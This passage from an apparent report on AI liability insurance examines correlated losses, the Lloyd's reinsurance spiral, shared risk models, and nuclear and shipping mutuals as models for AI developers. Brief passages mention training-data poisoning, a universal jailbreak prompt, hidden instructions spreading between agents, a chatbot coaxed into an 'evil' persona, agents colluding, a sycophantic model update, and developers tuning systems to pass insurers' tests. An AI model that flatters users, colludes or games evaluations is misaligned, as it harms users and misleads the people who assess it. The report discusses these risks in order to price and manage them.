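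Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. Suppose the thirty insurers have $60 million each, and each takes shares of policies on only two of the three models. Ten insurers cover each pair of models, so twenty share the policies on each model.

| | Insurers ruined if one model fails | Insurers ruined if two models fail | Paid to claimants if two models fail and they are owed $2 billion |
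|---|---|---|---|
| Each insurer covers one model | 10 | 20 | $1.2 billion |
| Each insurer covers two models | 0 | 10 | $1.6 billion |
| Each insurer covers all three | 0 | 30 | $1.8 billion |

Covering two models costs the claimants $200 million in the worst case shown, but twenty insurers survive, with only $10 million each. This advantage depends heavily on the insurers' capital. If each insurer had $40 million, one model failure would ruin twenty of the insurers that cover two models and none of those that cover all three.

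Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause its creditors to fail too. On a shared insurance policy, several liability prevents losses from spreading this way, because each insurer owes only its own share of a claim even if another fails. The danger here comes only from the insurers all having taken on the same risks.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, reach a similar conclusion about financial firms in general. Diversification that is best for each firm may be worse for society, which can be best off with less sharing and fewer massive collapses. They find that this depends critically on the probability distribution of the losses.

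### When the largest losses dominate

Sharing works best when no single loss is very large compared with the rest. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that sharing independent losses makes each insurer's results less variable when those losses have a finite average. In some mathematical models of catastrophes, losses have no finite average, and sharing them can make every insurer worse off.

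In one such model, a Pareto distribution, the loss is at least $1 million, and the chance that it exceeds any larger amount is $1 million divided by that amount. The chance is therefore 10% for $10 million, 1% for $100 million and 0.1% for $1 billion. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the expected loss, as do losses between $10 million and $100 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so with no upper limit the expected loss is infinite.

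Suppose two insurers each have $10 million of capital and hold one such loss, and the losses are independent. Each insurer has a 10% chance of ruin. If they split both losses equally, each insurer's chance of ruin rises to about 11.5%, because a loss above $19 million on either side now ruins both. The chance that both fail rises from 1% to about 11.5%. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that, for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, a shared portfolio is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum.

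Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) show in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that insurers that each start with one of these losses will not share them with one another. Passing the losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can tolerate more risk may still benefit both sides. If catastrophic AI liability behaves this way, insurers should look for new capital outside the industry before they trade the same risks among themselves.

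It is hard to tell whether AI losses have a tail thick enough to make their average infinite. For a Pareto tail, this happens when the exponent that sets its thickness is 1 or less. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and of well below 1 for large commercial property losses at two Lloyd's syndicates. For AI there are only scattered cases. CSIS's examples of losses from AI systems that confidently produce falsehoods include C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. These amounts differ widely, but a few cases picked from the news can't establish an exponent, and the Google figure is only the amount claimed.

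Chen and colleagues accept that no real dataset can prove that the average loss is infinite. Their main theorem covers losses that are independent or tend to offset each other. They found no natural model of positively correlated losses that gives the same result, apart from a mixture of independence and perfect correlation. AI losses are probably positively correlated, so the theorem is better read as a warning about very large losses than as a description of this market.

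### What a policy limit can do

Every liability policy with a limit has a finite expected loss, but that doesn't guarantee that sharing will help. In the two-insurer example, with a $15 million limit on each loss, sharing cuts the chance of ruin from 10% to about 2.5%. With a $20 million limit, sharing raises it to 11.5%, exactly as if there were no limit. Ibragimov and Walden's *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* shows more generally that sharing can fail to help even when losses have a maximum, if they are spread over a large enough range.

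So sharing works again when the limit is low compared with the insurers' capital. But in the example of 300 policies, a model failure still costs $1 billion because it triggers 100 policies, even though each has a limit of only $10 million. To cap that loss, an insurer has to cap its total exposure to each model, which requires knowing which models its policyholders use. The purpose of exposure reporting is to provide that information.

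Even when sharing widely would help every insurer, they may not arrange it on their own, because sharing among only a few can raise each one's chance of ruin. Suppose an insurer with $25 million of capital covers ten policies that all use one model, so a failure would cost it $100 million. Its chance of ruin is 1% a year. If it shares equally with an insurer that covers a second model, a failure of either model costs each of them $50 million, and the chance of ruin rises to 2%. With three models it is 3%. With five independent models, each failure costs an insurer only $20 million, so ruin takes two failures in a year, and the chance of that is 0.1%.

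No insurer in this example wants to take the first step, although all would gain if five of them took it together. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, another paper by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, describes a more general version of this problem, in which insurers refuse catastrophic risks and stay out of reinsurance even though the market has enough capacity to share them fully. The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers' owners can lose no more than they invested. The paper suggests that a central agency might help coordinate insurers. Such an agency might also help with insuring AI, but it could not create more independent models.

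Insurers could also keep AI risk separate from other business. Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee find in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures* that single-line insurers suit risks that are few or correlated, while multiline insurers suit risks that are numerous and mostly independent. AI liability looks more like the first kind. A company that sold only AI cover could fail without affecting anyone's home insurance, but its AI claimants could not draw on capital from other lines of business.

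### What could cause many claims at once

Assuming three models simplifies the real market only slightly. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one provider's model could quickly affect every product built on it, and deliberate changes can have the same effect. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A provider can also change thousands of customers' risks at once by retiring a model they rely on.

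Products that use different models may still depend on the same cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on. In November 2026, Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Widely used applications are another shared point of failure. For example, researchers found a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from any agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

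Some causes could affect all providers at once. Attackers might poison data that every developer uses for training, find a prompt that defeats every model's safeguards, or write a hidden instruction that one agent passes to the next. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. But even a small chance of one makes the worst case much more likely. Suppose a quarter of each model's 1% chance of failure comes from a weakness all three share. The standard deviation of the yearly total rises only from $172 million to about $211 million, but the chance of losing the full $3 billion rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 400.

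A single appeal ruling that expanded AI liability could also cause losses across all the models, by making hundreds of businesses liable for past conduct. Trout and colleagues note that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly. If a ruling triggered all 300 policies, the insurers would owe $3 billion. Thirty insurers with $50 million each would have only $1.5 billion to pay it, however they had divided the policies among themselves.

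The hardest cause to model is interaction between different companies' AI agents. Agents that work properly when tested alone might fail to coordinate, work against each other or collude when they interact. They could also set off feedback loops like those between trading algorithms that have crashed markets. Trout and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to act as an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. No such episode has yet caused a catastrophe, and Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people in the world study these failures full-time.

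### What limits a common failure

A total failure is less likely in the AI industry than in the example. Each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, so one flaw need not affect all its customers. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider. If backups saved 60 of the 100 policyholders on a failed model, the loss would fall from $1 billion to $400 million. Thirty insurers sharing that loss would owe $13.3 million each, and all would survive with only $25 million of capital each. If the insurers had specialised and the 40 claims fell evenly on ten of them, those ten would owe $40 million each and fail. Sharing is therefore more useful when other measures reduce the losses from a common failure.

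A backup provider helps most in an outage, when the failure is obvious. It helps much less if a model has been giving subtly bad medical advice for months, because nobody will switch until the harm is discovered. The backup may also not be independent. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports on research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that apparently separate AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of reaching decisions. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, draws the same lesson from this research for insurance brokers.

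Quick patching is a more dependable advantage. Developers rebuild much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause harm than a toxic material that sits in buildings for decades. A patch doesn't undo past harm, though, and frequent updates give providers more chances to introduce a new flaw everywhere at once.

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions", but they expect this to change quickly as businesses depend more on a few providers. Their view of the current risk seems right for specialist AI policies, which have low limits and can exclude large outages at model providers. It is harder to accept for the market as a whole, because Trout and colleagues also report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, and exclusions in specialist policies do not reduce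 that exposure.

To enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model, an insurer also has to show that the policyholder's own software, data or instructions did not cause the loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators might run the same prompts on the bare model and compare the answers, which is possible only if the policyholder kept adequate logs and the provider still offers that version. If the exclusion holds, the businesses that relied on the model bear the losses themselves, all at the same time.

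## How shared exposure went unseen at Lloyd's and in catastrophe models

An insurer can limit its share of a common failure only if it knows how much of that failure it has already insured. In the 1980s many London underwriters didn't know, because they had reinsured one another in loops that none of them could trace. Catastrophe insurers have since run into a related problem, because firms with separate customers rely on the same few risk models and so tend to make the same mistakes.

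### How a reinsurance spiral works

Excess-of-loss reinsurance pays the part of an insurer's loss above a fixed amount, called the retention, up to a limit. Suppose syndicates A, B and C each have a retention of $10 million per event. Above that, A has bought $150 million of reinsurance from B, B has bought $100 million from C, and C has bought $150 million from A. An oil platform that A insures then suffers a $60 million loss.

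A keeps $10 million and claims $50 million from B. B keeps $10 million and claims $40 million from C, which keeps $10 million and claims $30 million from A. But A has already used its retention for this event, so it passes the whole $30 million to B. The claim goes round until B has used all its reinsurance, and the next time it arrives, B has to pay.

| Round | A claims from B | B claims from C | C claims from A |
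|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $30 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $140 million | $100 million | $90 million |

A and C each lose $10 million and B loses $40 million, which adds up to the original $60 million. Yet the syndicates have recorded $390 million of claims, $60 million for the platform and $330 million from one another. B never insured the platform, but it lost the most because it had bought the least reinsurance.

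If B had bought $200 million of cover, A would have run out of cover first and lost the $40 million instead, and recorded claims would have reached $480 million. B's extra reinsurance would have protected B without adding any capital to the market. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the London Market* measures a market's capacity for a risk by adding up the amounts its insurers are willing to keep. The capacity here is $30 million, although the three syndicates have bought $400 million of reinsurance. Any loss above $30 million must cost at least one of them more than it planned.

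The claims start to multiply abruptly. A platform loss of $30 million produces only $60 million of recorded claims, because the three retentions absorb it in one round. A loss of $31 million produces $332 million, because the last $1 million circulates until B's cover is used up. Bain finds a similar jump in a model of 200 insurers that cover an oil rig and place some of their reinsurance outside the group. A $300 million loss generates $600 million of claims, and a $301 million loss generates just over $1,300 million. Fifty of the insurers have bought less reinsurance than the rest. A $550 million loss on the rig costs each of those fifty $6 million and each of the other 150 $1 million.

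The real spiral had hundreds of participants and many layers of cover. Most of its contracts protected a reinsurer's whole portfolio, or all its business of one kind, so an underwriter couldn't recognise a risk it had already taken on elsewhere. Bain adds that subscription placing made this harder by multiplying the contracts and obscuring the underlying risks. The slip recorded every insurer's share of the original policy, but that was little help to someone reinsuring an entire portfolio several steps away.

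### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Bell (2014), in *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral*, reports that the $1.4 billion insured loss led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 excess-of-loss policies. The recorded total may have reached $15 billion, more than ten times the original loss. (Bell elsewhere gives the original loss as £1.4 billion, but the ratio fits only the dollar figure.)

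Redmond (1990) cites an earlier estimate that put the spiral's claims at about $7 billion, and points out that this was not a real cost, though it did cause cash-flow problems and some extra expense. The cash-flow problems were serious because new rules made Lloyd's syndicates pay claims within seven days, while they typically waited about 28 days to recover the money from their own reinsurers. By October 1989 the worst-hit syndicates had asked their members for more money.

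Lloyd's bore 55% of the loss, according to Bain, although reinsurance should have spread it around the world. Lloyd's also bore 36% of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and from the European storms of 1990. An independent estimate had put its likely share of a major American storm in 1984 at only 15%. Few reinsurers outside London wanted this business, and those that took it often reinsured it back into London. Pinsent Masons explains that liability eventually fell on the participants who had used up their reinsurance. At Lloyd's, the money then came from the Names, individual members with unlimited liability.

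The spiral also delayed reinsurers in learning how much they had lost. A reinsurer that stayed out of it knew 82% of its loss from Hurricane Alicia four months after the storm struck in August 1983. A leading reinsurer inside the spiral recorded a loss at the end of 1987 that was forty times the figure it had recorded at the end of 1983. It could have believed for several years that its prices were adequate.

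Bad luck also contributed to the losses, but it doesn't explain why so few syndicates bore so much of the cost. An actuary calculated that the chance of catastrophe losses worse than those of 1989 was 1 in 125, and for 1990 it was 1 in 47.

### How underwriters mispriced the top layers

Higher layers of reinsurance normally cost less because fewer losses reach them, but this reasoning fails in a spiral. In the three-syndicate example, any platform loss above $30 million uses up all of B's cover, so the last $10 million is as likely to pay as the middle $10 million. London underwriters nevertheless charged much less for the top layers. Bell says rates of 2% were not uncommon there, so a syndicate could earn £1 million by taking on £50 million of exposure, and one full claim would have used up fifty years of premiums.

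Mr Justice Phillips, who heard two of the main cases Names brought over these losses, called the upper layers "grossly underrated" (quoted in Bain). To price them rationally, an underwriter would have had to know the structure of all the contracts underneath, which was hardly practicable. Some underwriters understood what was happening and could accept lower layers at a good price, pass their exposure to higher layers for less, and keep the difference at little risk. The low price of the higher layers therefore did not mean that informed underwriters thought them safe.

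Lloyd's commissioned an inquiry under Sir David Walker, which reported in June 1992. Walker's committee found no fraud or conspiracy, and thought ordinary commercial motives explained the spiral's growth. Competition had pushed prices down, marine underwriters had entered a business they didn't know well, and brokers earned 10% each time they arranged another reinsurance. The committee was much harsher about competence, finding that some underwriters and agents fell well below good practice.

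It also criticised Lloyd's for supervising syndicates mainly by their premium income, which is a poor guide to exposure when prices are falling. A syndicate that sold cover at 4% one year and 2% the next could report the same income while doubling what it might have to pay.

### What Lloyd's changed

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion over the 1988–1992 underwriting years. The spiral was one cause, and a large number of American asbestos and pollution claims was another. Many of those claims were on old policies that covered harm done while the policy was in force, however late the claim. Insurers had badly underestimated the original asbestos losses, whereas in the spiral they knew roughly what the original losses were but not who would end up paying them. Bain cites an estimate that certain syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on spiral-type business in 1989–1992. The years differ slightly, so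 subtracting this figure from the £8 billion does not give the asbestos losses.

The biggest reforms dealt with how to pay for both problems. From 1994 Lloyd's admitted companies as members with limited liability, and by 2012 they supplied 97% of its capacity. In 1996 Lloyd's moved liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, so that new investors would not inherit them. Lloyd's had little choice, since the net value of its Central Fund had fallen from £800 million in 1993 to £21 million in 1995.

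Neither reform would have prevented another spiral. Reinsurers did more to prevent one by raising prices, refusing to cover other London reinsurers' excess-of-loss business, and making buyers keep part of every claim. After Hurricane Hugo, buyers outside the marine market normally kept 10%. If each syndicate in the three-syndicate example also has to keep 10% of every claim above its retention, the circulating claim shrinks at each step and nobody runs out of cover. A loses about $22 million instead of $10 million, B $20 million instead of $40 million, and C $18 million instead of $10 million. The syndicates still record about $330 million of claims, but the loss is spread much as a buyer of reinsurance would expect.

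Sorting out the old claims took far longer. Courts established that some claims from the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 and the seizure of aircraft in Kuwait in 1990 should not have entered the spiral in the form they did. By then nobody could trace these claims through the contracts, and their settlement stopped for nearly a decade. In 2009 an English court let Equitas use an actuarial model to estimate what each reinsurer owed.

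### When insurers rely on the same risk model

Two insurers can share an exposure without ever doing business with each other. If both use a risk model that underestimates floods, both will insure too many houses on flood plains and hold too little capital. (A risk model here is a tool for estimating losses, not an AI model.)

The Lloyd's insurer Amlin and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute convened the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party to study this problem. Its members included people from catastrophe-model vendors, a rating agency and the Bank of England. It published its findings in 2015 in *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*.

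Some of the errors insurers share come from the data. If insurers replace every missing entry with a local average, they may all misjudge the same kind of building. Other shared errors come from losses that models omit. Floods in Thailand in 2011 closed factories, and their customers elsewhere lost business as a result, a kind of loss that standard catastrophe models left out. Lloyd's estimated its liability from the floods at £1.4 billion.

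Organisational pressures can also lead insurers to use the same models. A good catastrophe model is expensive to build and cheap to copy, so a few vendors dominate the market. Regulators have to approve many of the models that insurers use to set their capital, and they may look hardest at results they don't expect. Managers are also less likely to be blamed for picking the standard model than an unusual one, even if both turn out wrong.

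People search for errors when a result surprises them and stop when it looks right, so errors that produce a plausible answer go uncorrected. Underwriters who always have a model to consult may also lose the skill to notice when it fails, much as pilots can lose the habit of flying by hand.

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party turned these ideas into a scorecard. An insurer rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by 5. The worst possible score is 100. The table shows the weights and the ratings of a fictional insurer over two years.

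| Factor | Weight | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Level of detail in the data | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity of models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Choosing models for reasons other than quality | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Dependence on very few suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Results that arrive too often for anyone to review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Failure to check results that look normal | 7 | 4 | 4 |
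| Weak control of the modelling process | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Concentration of insured risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Business in markets that push prices too low | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Total score | | 61.6 | 57.8 |

The fictional insurer improves mainly because new suppliers have entered the market, but it loses much of the gain by concentrating its business. For model diversity, the working party uses entropy, a measure of how evenly an insurer relies on its models. If *x*ᵢ is the share of reliance on model *i*, and there are *N* models, the measure is

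−Σ *x*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ / ln *N*

It equals 1 when the insurer relies on all its models equally and 0 when it uses only one. The fictional insurer relies on one model for about 71% of its decisions and on two others for about 14% each, which gives 0.72.

Thirty insurers that each relied equally on the same three models would all get a perfect 1 on this measure, although they would all share the same blend of errors. The working party calls its scorecard "local" and wants regulators or Lloyd's to monitor the industry as a whole. It based the weights on expert opinion, simulations and a pilot study of underwriters. It warns against using the score for regulation or for comparing firms, because people would learn to manipulate it. The scorecard is more useful as a list of questions for an insurer to ask itself than as a measurement.

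### A simulated market with one to four risk models

*A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) tests what happens when insurers use different risk models. Amlin's successor, MS Amlin, funded the research. The simulated market contains customers, insurers, reinsurers, shareholders and investors in catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a disaster strikes. It has 20,000 properties of equal value in four regions. Catastrophes strike each region at random and destroy between a quarter and all of its insured value, with smaller losses more common.

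The market starts with 20 insurers and four reinsurers. New firms enter over time, and firms leave if they go bankrupt or can't find enough business. Each firm uses one risk model to estimate, for every region, the loss that it should exceed only once in 200 years. It tries to hold at least twice the largest of these estimates in capital, and turns down business that would require more capital than it has.

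Each risk model is set to estimate the risk at half its true level in one region and twice its true level in the other three. When all firms share one model, they all underestimate the same region. With two models, half the firms underestimate the first region and half the second, and so on up to four models. The models are equally accurate, so any difference in the results comes from their diversity.

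Heinrich and colleagues ran each of the four versions of the market 400 times, with the same catastrophes in every version. Each run covered 4,000 simulated months. The table shows the number of episodes, across all 400 runs, in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt.

| Risk models in use | Standard safety margin, with reinsurance | Standard margin, no reinsurance | Half the margin, with reinsurance | Half the margin, no reinsurance |
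|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the standard market, going from one risk model to four cut these episodes by 63%, from about ten per run to about four. With one model, the worst episodes bankrupted around a third of all firms. With four, the market also supported about 68 insurers on average instead of 52, and left fewer properties uninsured.

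The average premium was only about 1% higher with four models than with one, so a customer looking at prices would have had almost no sign that one market was much more fragile than the other.

Capital mattered more than model diversity. Firms that shared one model but held the standard safety margin had 4,212 large episodes, while firms that used four models with half the margin had 10,323. In this simulation, a regulator who could require only one of the two would do better to require the capital.

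Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large episodes with a single model and the standard margin. But it increased the number when there were several models, by 27% with four, because a reinsurer's failure could leave many insurers without the money they were counting on.

These results probably overstate how much diversity would help in practice. Each of the four models is designed to underestimate a different region, whereas real models often draw on the same historical data. If all four had underestimated the same region, adding models would not have helped. The simulated firms also never correct their models, even after centuries of evidence. The simulation can't show insurers disagreeing about price, because the market sets one premium for everybody based on how much capital the industry has. It also has no leads or followers, since each customer buys from a single insurer.

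Real insurers, however, have been moving towards using a single model. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, where the share using only one vendor's catastrophe model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The share using all three main vendors' models fell from 21% to zero.

### The case for common models

A good common model can still make every insurer that uses it safer. Suppose thirty insurers each build their own model, and each has an independent 5% chance of badly underestimating some peril. A vendor with better data offers them a model with only a 2% chance of doing so. If all thirty switch, the average number that badly underestimate the peril falls from 1.5 to 0.6. But all thirty now have a 2% chance of being wrong together. Before the switch, the chance that ten or more were wrong was about one in a million.

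A common model also removes the kind of random variation that the noise audit found among underwriters at one company. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party calls the benefits of models "undeniable". Insurers can use them to compare very different risks on one scale and to test how a portfolio would perform in a disaster. The resulting control lowers the cost of capital and makes insurance more affordable.

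Regulators also benefit, because a supervisor can examine three models closely but not two hundred, and can add up exposures across a market only if insurers report them consistently. The spiral grew in a market that had no such total, so it is evidence for keeping common records of who has insured what. Insurers could keep those records without adopting a common opinion of how likely the losses are, which the simulation is evidence against.

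### What carries over to AI cover

Sharing an AI policy does not create a spiral. If twenty insurers each take 5% of a developer's policy and keep their shares, a $100 million loss produces $100 million of claims. A spiral can form only in the reinsurance that those insurers buy afterwards, which does not appear on the slip.

Two conditions that contributed to the spiral could return. Few reinsurers outside London wanted catastrophe business in the 1980s, and if few want AI liability, insurers may have to buy reinsurance from firms that already have the same exposure. Reinsurance of a whole portfolio also covers silent AI exposure unless the contract excludes it, so a reinsurer could cover the same AI model's failures through a dozen insurers without seeing the model's name. A large spiral in specialist AI cover is unlikely for now because those policies have low limits. The risk from silent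 cover is harder to judge because nobody has added up how much of it exists.

Shared error is a more immediate concern. AI insurers don't yet have a dominant vendor of risk models, and the specialists use quite different methods, from simulated attacks to records of lawsuits. As the market grows, the economics that favoured a few catastrophe-model vendors could also favour a few AI evaluators. Hiring a second evaluator might help less than it seems, because it could make the same errors as the first. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party describes an attempt to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. The teams made similar errors in the same places.

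AI evaluation also differs from catastrophe modelling because it can change the risk it measures. Underestimating a hurricane doesn't make it more likely, but developers change their systems to pass the tests that insurers require. If a widely used standard overlooks a weakness, insurers will underprice it and developers will have less reason to fix it, which could make claims more likely. A good standard could remove a danger from hundreds of products at once. The working party gives the Year 2000 computer bug as an example of this helpful effect, because predictions of failure led companies to repair their systems before the date arrived.

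## Mutual insurance and shared liability among AI developers

AI developers know their own systems far better than any insurer or outside evaluator. A mutual formed by several developers could use that knowledge to set prices, and each member would have money at stake in its rivals' safety. Proposals for such a mutual draw on nuclear power and shipping, where companies have shared losses for decades and have had to settle how much each one pays.

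### How nuclear operators share a loss

American utilities were at first reluctant to build nuclear power plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the law that Congress passed in response. The 1957 law makes a reactor's owner liable for all damage to the public from an accident, up to a cap, and requires the owner to carry insurance. Every other American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, so insurers can't take on nuclear liability through policies that don't mention it, as they have done with AI.

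According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant site carried $500 million of liability cover in 2025, and a site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million a year for it. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. ANI's engineers inspect the sites, and Trout reports that poor results can lead to a surcharge on the premium.

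ANI's capital comes from insurers, so it is not a mutual. It works more like a Lloyd's consortium, in which one office underwrites for many companies. A draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress lists the obstacles that nuclear insurers faced: possible catastrophes, no credible way to predict them, very few reactors to spread the risk across, and little premium income. Insurers of frontier AI developers face the same four obstacles, with few developers instead of few reactors.

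Reactor operators share the part of a loss above $500 million. They owe an equal amount for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. The legal term for this payment is a retrospective premium, because operators pay it only after an accident. If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, ANI would pay $500 million and operators would pay about $26.3 million for each reactor, including the one that failed. A company with ten reactors would owe $263 million.

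The operators' layer can supply about $15 billion, and a possible 5% surcharge would bring the total from both layers to $16.3 billion. (Trout and colleagues' blueprint gives an older figure of about $13 billion for the operators' layer.) But victims might have to wait for the money, because the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year. At that rate, an owner would need more than six years to pay the maximum. The limit protects operators, some of which might otherwise fail. In its draft, the NRC found that the most the operators it selected could afford was between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor.

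For large reactors, the law promises less than Trout and colleagues suggest when they describe the government as the system's third layer. Congress must consider further compensation if the damage exceeds the cap, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law doesn't say where the money would come from. The uncovered amount could be large. In studies that the NRC collected, operators estimated that the most extreme accidents would cause between $6 billion and $57 billion in economic costs outside the plant. Critics consider the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents.

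The operators' layer is the part of the system that most resembles a developer mutual. Congress added it in 1975, and it has never had to pay because no accident has reached it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost ANI about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses.

Nuclear operators do own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), but it covers damage to their own plants and the cost of cleaning them up. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL aims to be able to pay two full-limit losses, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. If it runs short, it can stop distributing surpluses and charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. AM Best says NEIL has never made such a charge, but it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral so that they could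 pay one.

### Shipowners' clubs

Shipping has the closest precedent for a developer mutual, because its protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs insure shipowners against claims by other people, such as injured crew and the owners of damaged cargo. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces the clubs to 1855, a year after a British law exposed shipowners to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

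Each club pays its members' ordinary claims and shares any claim above $10 million with the other clubs. Together they buy reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion. The members pay for any loss beyond that, up to about $9 billion. If a collision caused $4 billion of damage, shipowners around the world would have to pay the last $900 million.

| Arrangement | What it covers | How it sets contributions |
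|---|---|---|
| ANI | Harm to the public, up to $500 million per site | A premium for each site, with surcharges after poor inspections |
| Operators' layer under Price-Anderson | Harm to the public above $500 million | An equal charge per reactor after an accident, up to $158 million plus 5% |
| NEIL | Operators' own plants and clean-up costs | An annual premium, and up to ten times as much again if NEIL needs it |
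| P&I clubs | Shipowners' liability to others | Regular contributions, higher for members with poor safety, and further payments after an extreme claim |

Afroze argues that members have reason to prevent accidents because everyone pays for a large one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the owner of one ship among thousands pays almost none of their own claim once the others have paid their shares. The clubs' power to charge a careless owner more, or to refuse cover, probably gives owners a stronger reason to prevent accidents.

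Even when the charge per unit is equal, the parties can disagree about what counts as a unit. Under the nuclear law, six small reactors of 120 megawatts each at one plant count as a single reactor, so together they would owe up to $165.9 million after an accident, rather than up to $995.6 million if each were charged separately. AI developers would have to decide whether to pay per company, per model or per unit of computing power, and each would presumably prefer the measure under which it owed the least.

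### Four proposals for AI

Trout wants governments to require a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and nuclear harms, or failures that spread through many AI agents. Trout calls this mandate narrow and deep. Trout thinks a broad, shallow mandate, with limits around $100 million and many exclusions, would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes or treat them as a small part of a larger policy.

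Trout expects the ordinary market to fail somewhere above $500 million of cover. Developers could then form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them, or the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a compulsory pool that would cost developers more. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with its own captive insurer. Insurers mentioned annual premiums of 6–10% of the limit to Trout, although for much smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

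Trout's employer arranges AI insurance and could gain from a mandate, but Trout proposed compulsory insurance on the nuclear model before taking the job, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Under that proposal, only developers in the supply chain would be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, and the law would cap their total liability. Trout argued that a cap far above what a developer could pay takes away little incentive to be careful, and suggested that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would not make developers any safer.

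The blueprint by Trout and colleagues includes a mutual in a layered tower of cover. They don't expect conventional insurers to supply most of the money for an AI catastrophe, so developers would insure one another through the mutual, with help from reinsurers. Catastrophe bonds could add some outside capital. The government would pay for losses above the private layers, and in return it could demand security measures or premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models, which no private evaluator could produce.

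*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a plan that needs no insurer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the law would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. The plan is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the debts of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers might then voluntarily form a mutual to protect themselves from this liability. Friedman's shorter account, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), adds that ordinary catastrophe insurance, if anyone sold it, would only raise the level of losses at which the other developers start paying.

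Friedman would normally make the responsible developer use up all its own resources before the other developers pay, so that it gains as little as possible from their help. But Friedman allows exceptions, such as when the developer is close to a major safety breakthrough, and suggests that the others could lend the money. Such an exception should worry legislators more than it worries copycat rivals, because every developer could say that its research was too important to lose.

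Afroze proposes compulsory pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, whose members would be both AI vendors and the organisations that use their systems. An employer would have to join if it used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a negligent member. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Like the P&I clubs, these pools would have far more members than a mutual of frontier developers, although many members would depend on the same few models.

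### Five developers and a $10 billion loss

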